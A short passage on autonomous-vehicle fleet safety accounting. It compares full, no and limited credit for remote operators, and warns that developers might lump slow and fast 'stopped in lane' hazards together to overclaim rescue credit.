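Full credit for remote operators makes the fleet look about eight times as safe as it is. Giving no credit overstates the risk, but it is much simpler to defend and is acceptable if the developer can still meet its risk limit. Limited credit gives the right total, but only because the example supplies the values 20 and 2, which are difficult to measure in practice.

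Developers can also abuse the distinction between slow and fast hazards, since they decide how to classify each event. A car stopped in a traffic lane may have several minutes before another vehicle approaches from behind at three in the morning, but only a few seconds at rush hour. A developer that puts both cases in a single "stopped in lane" category could claim credit for rescues that would come too late.
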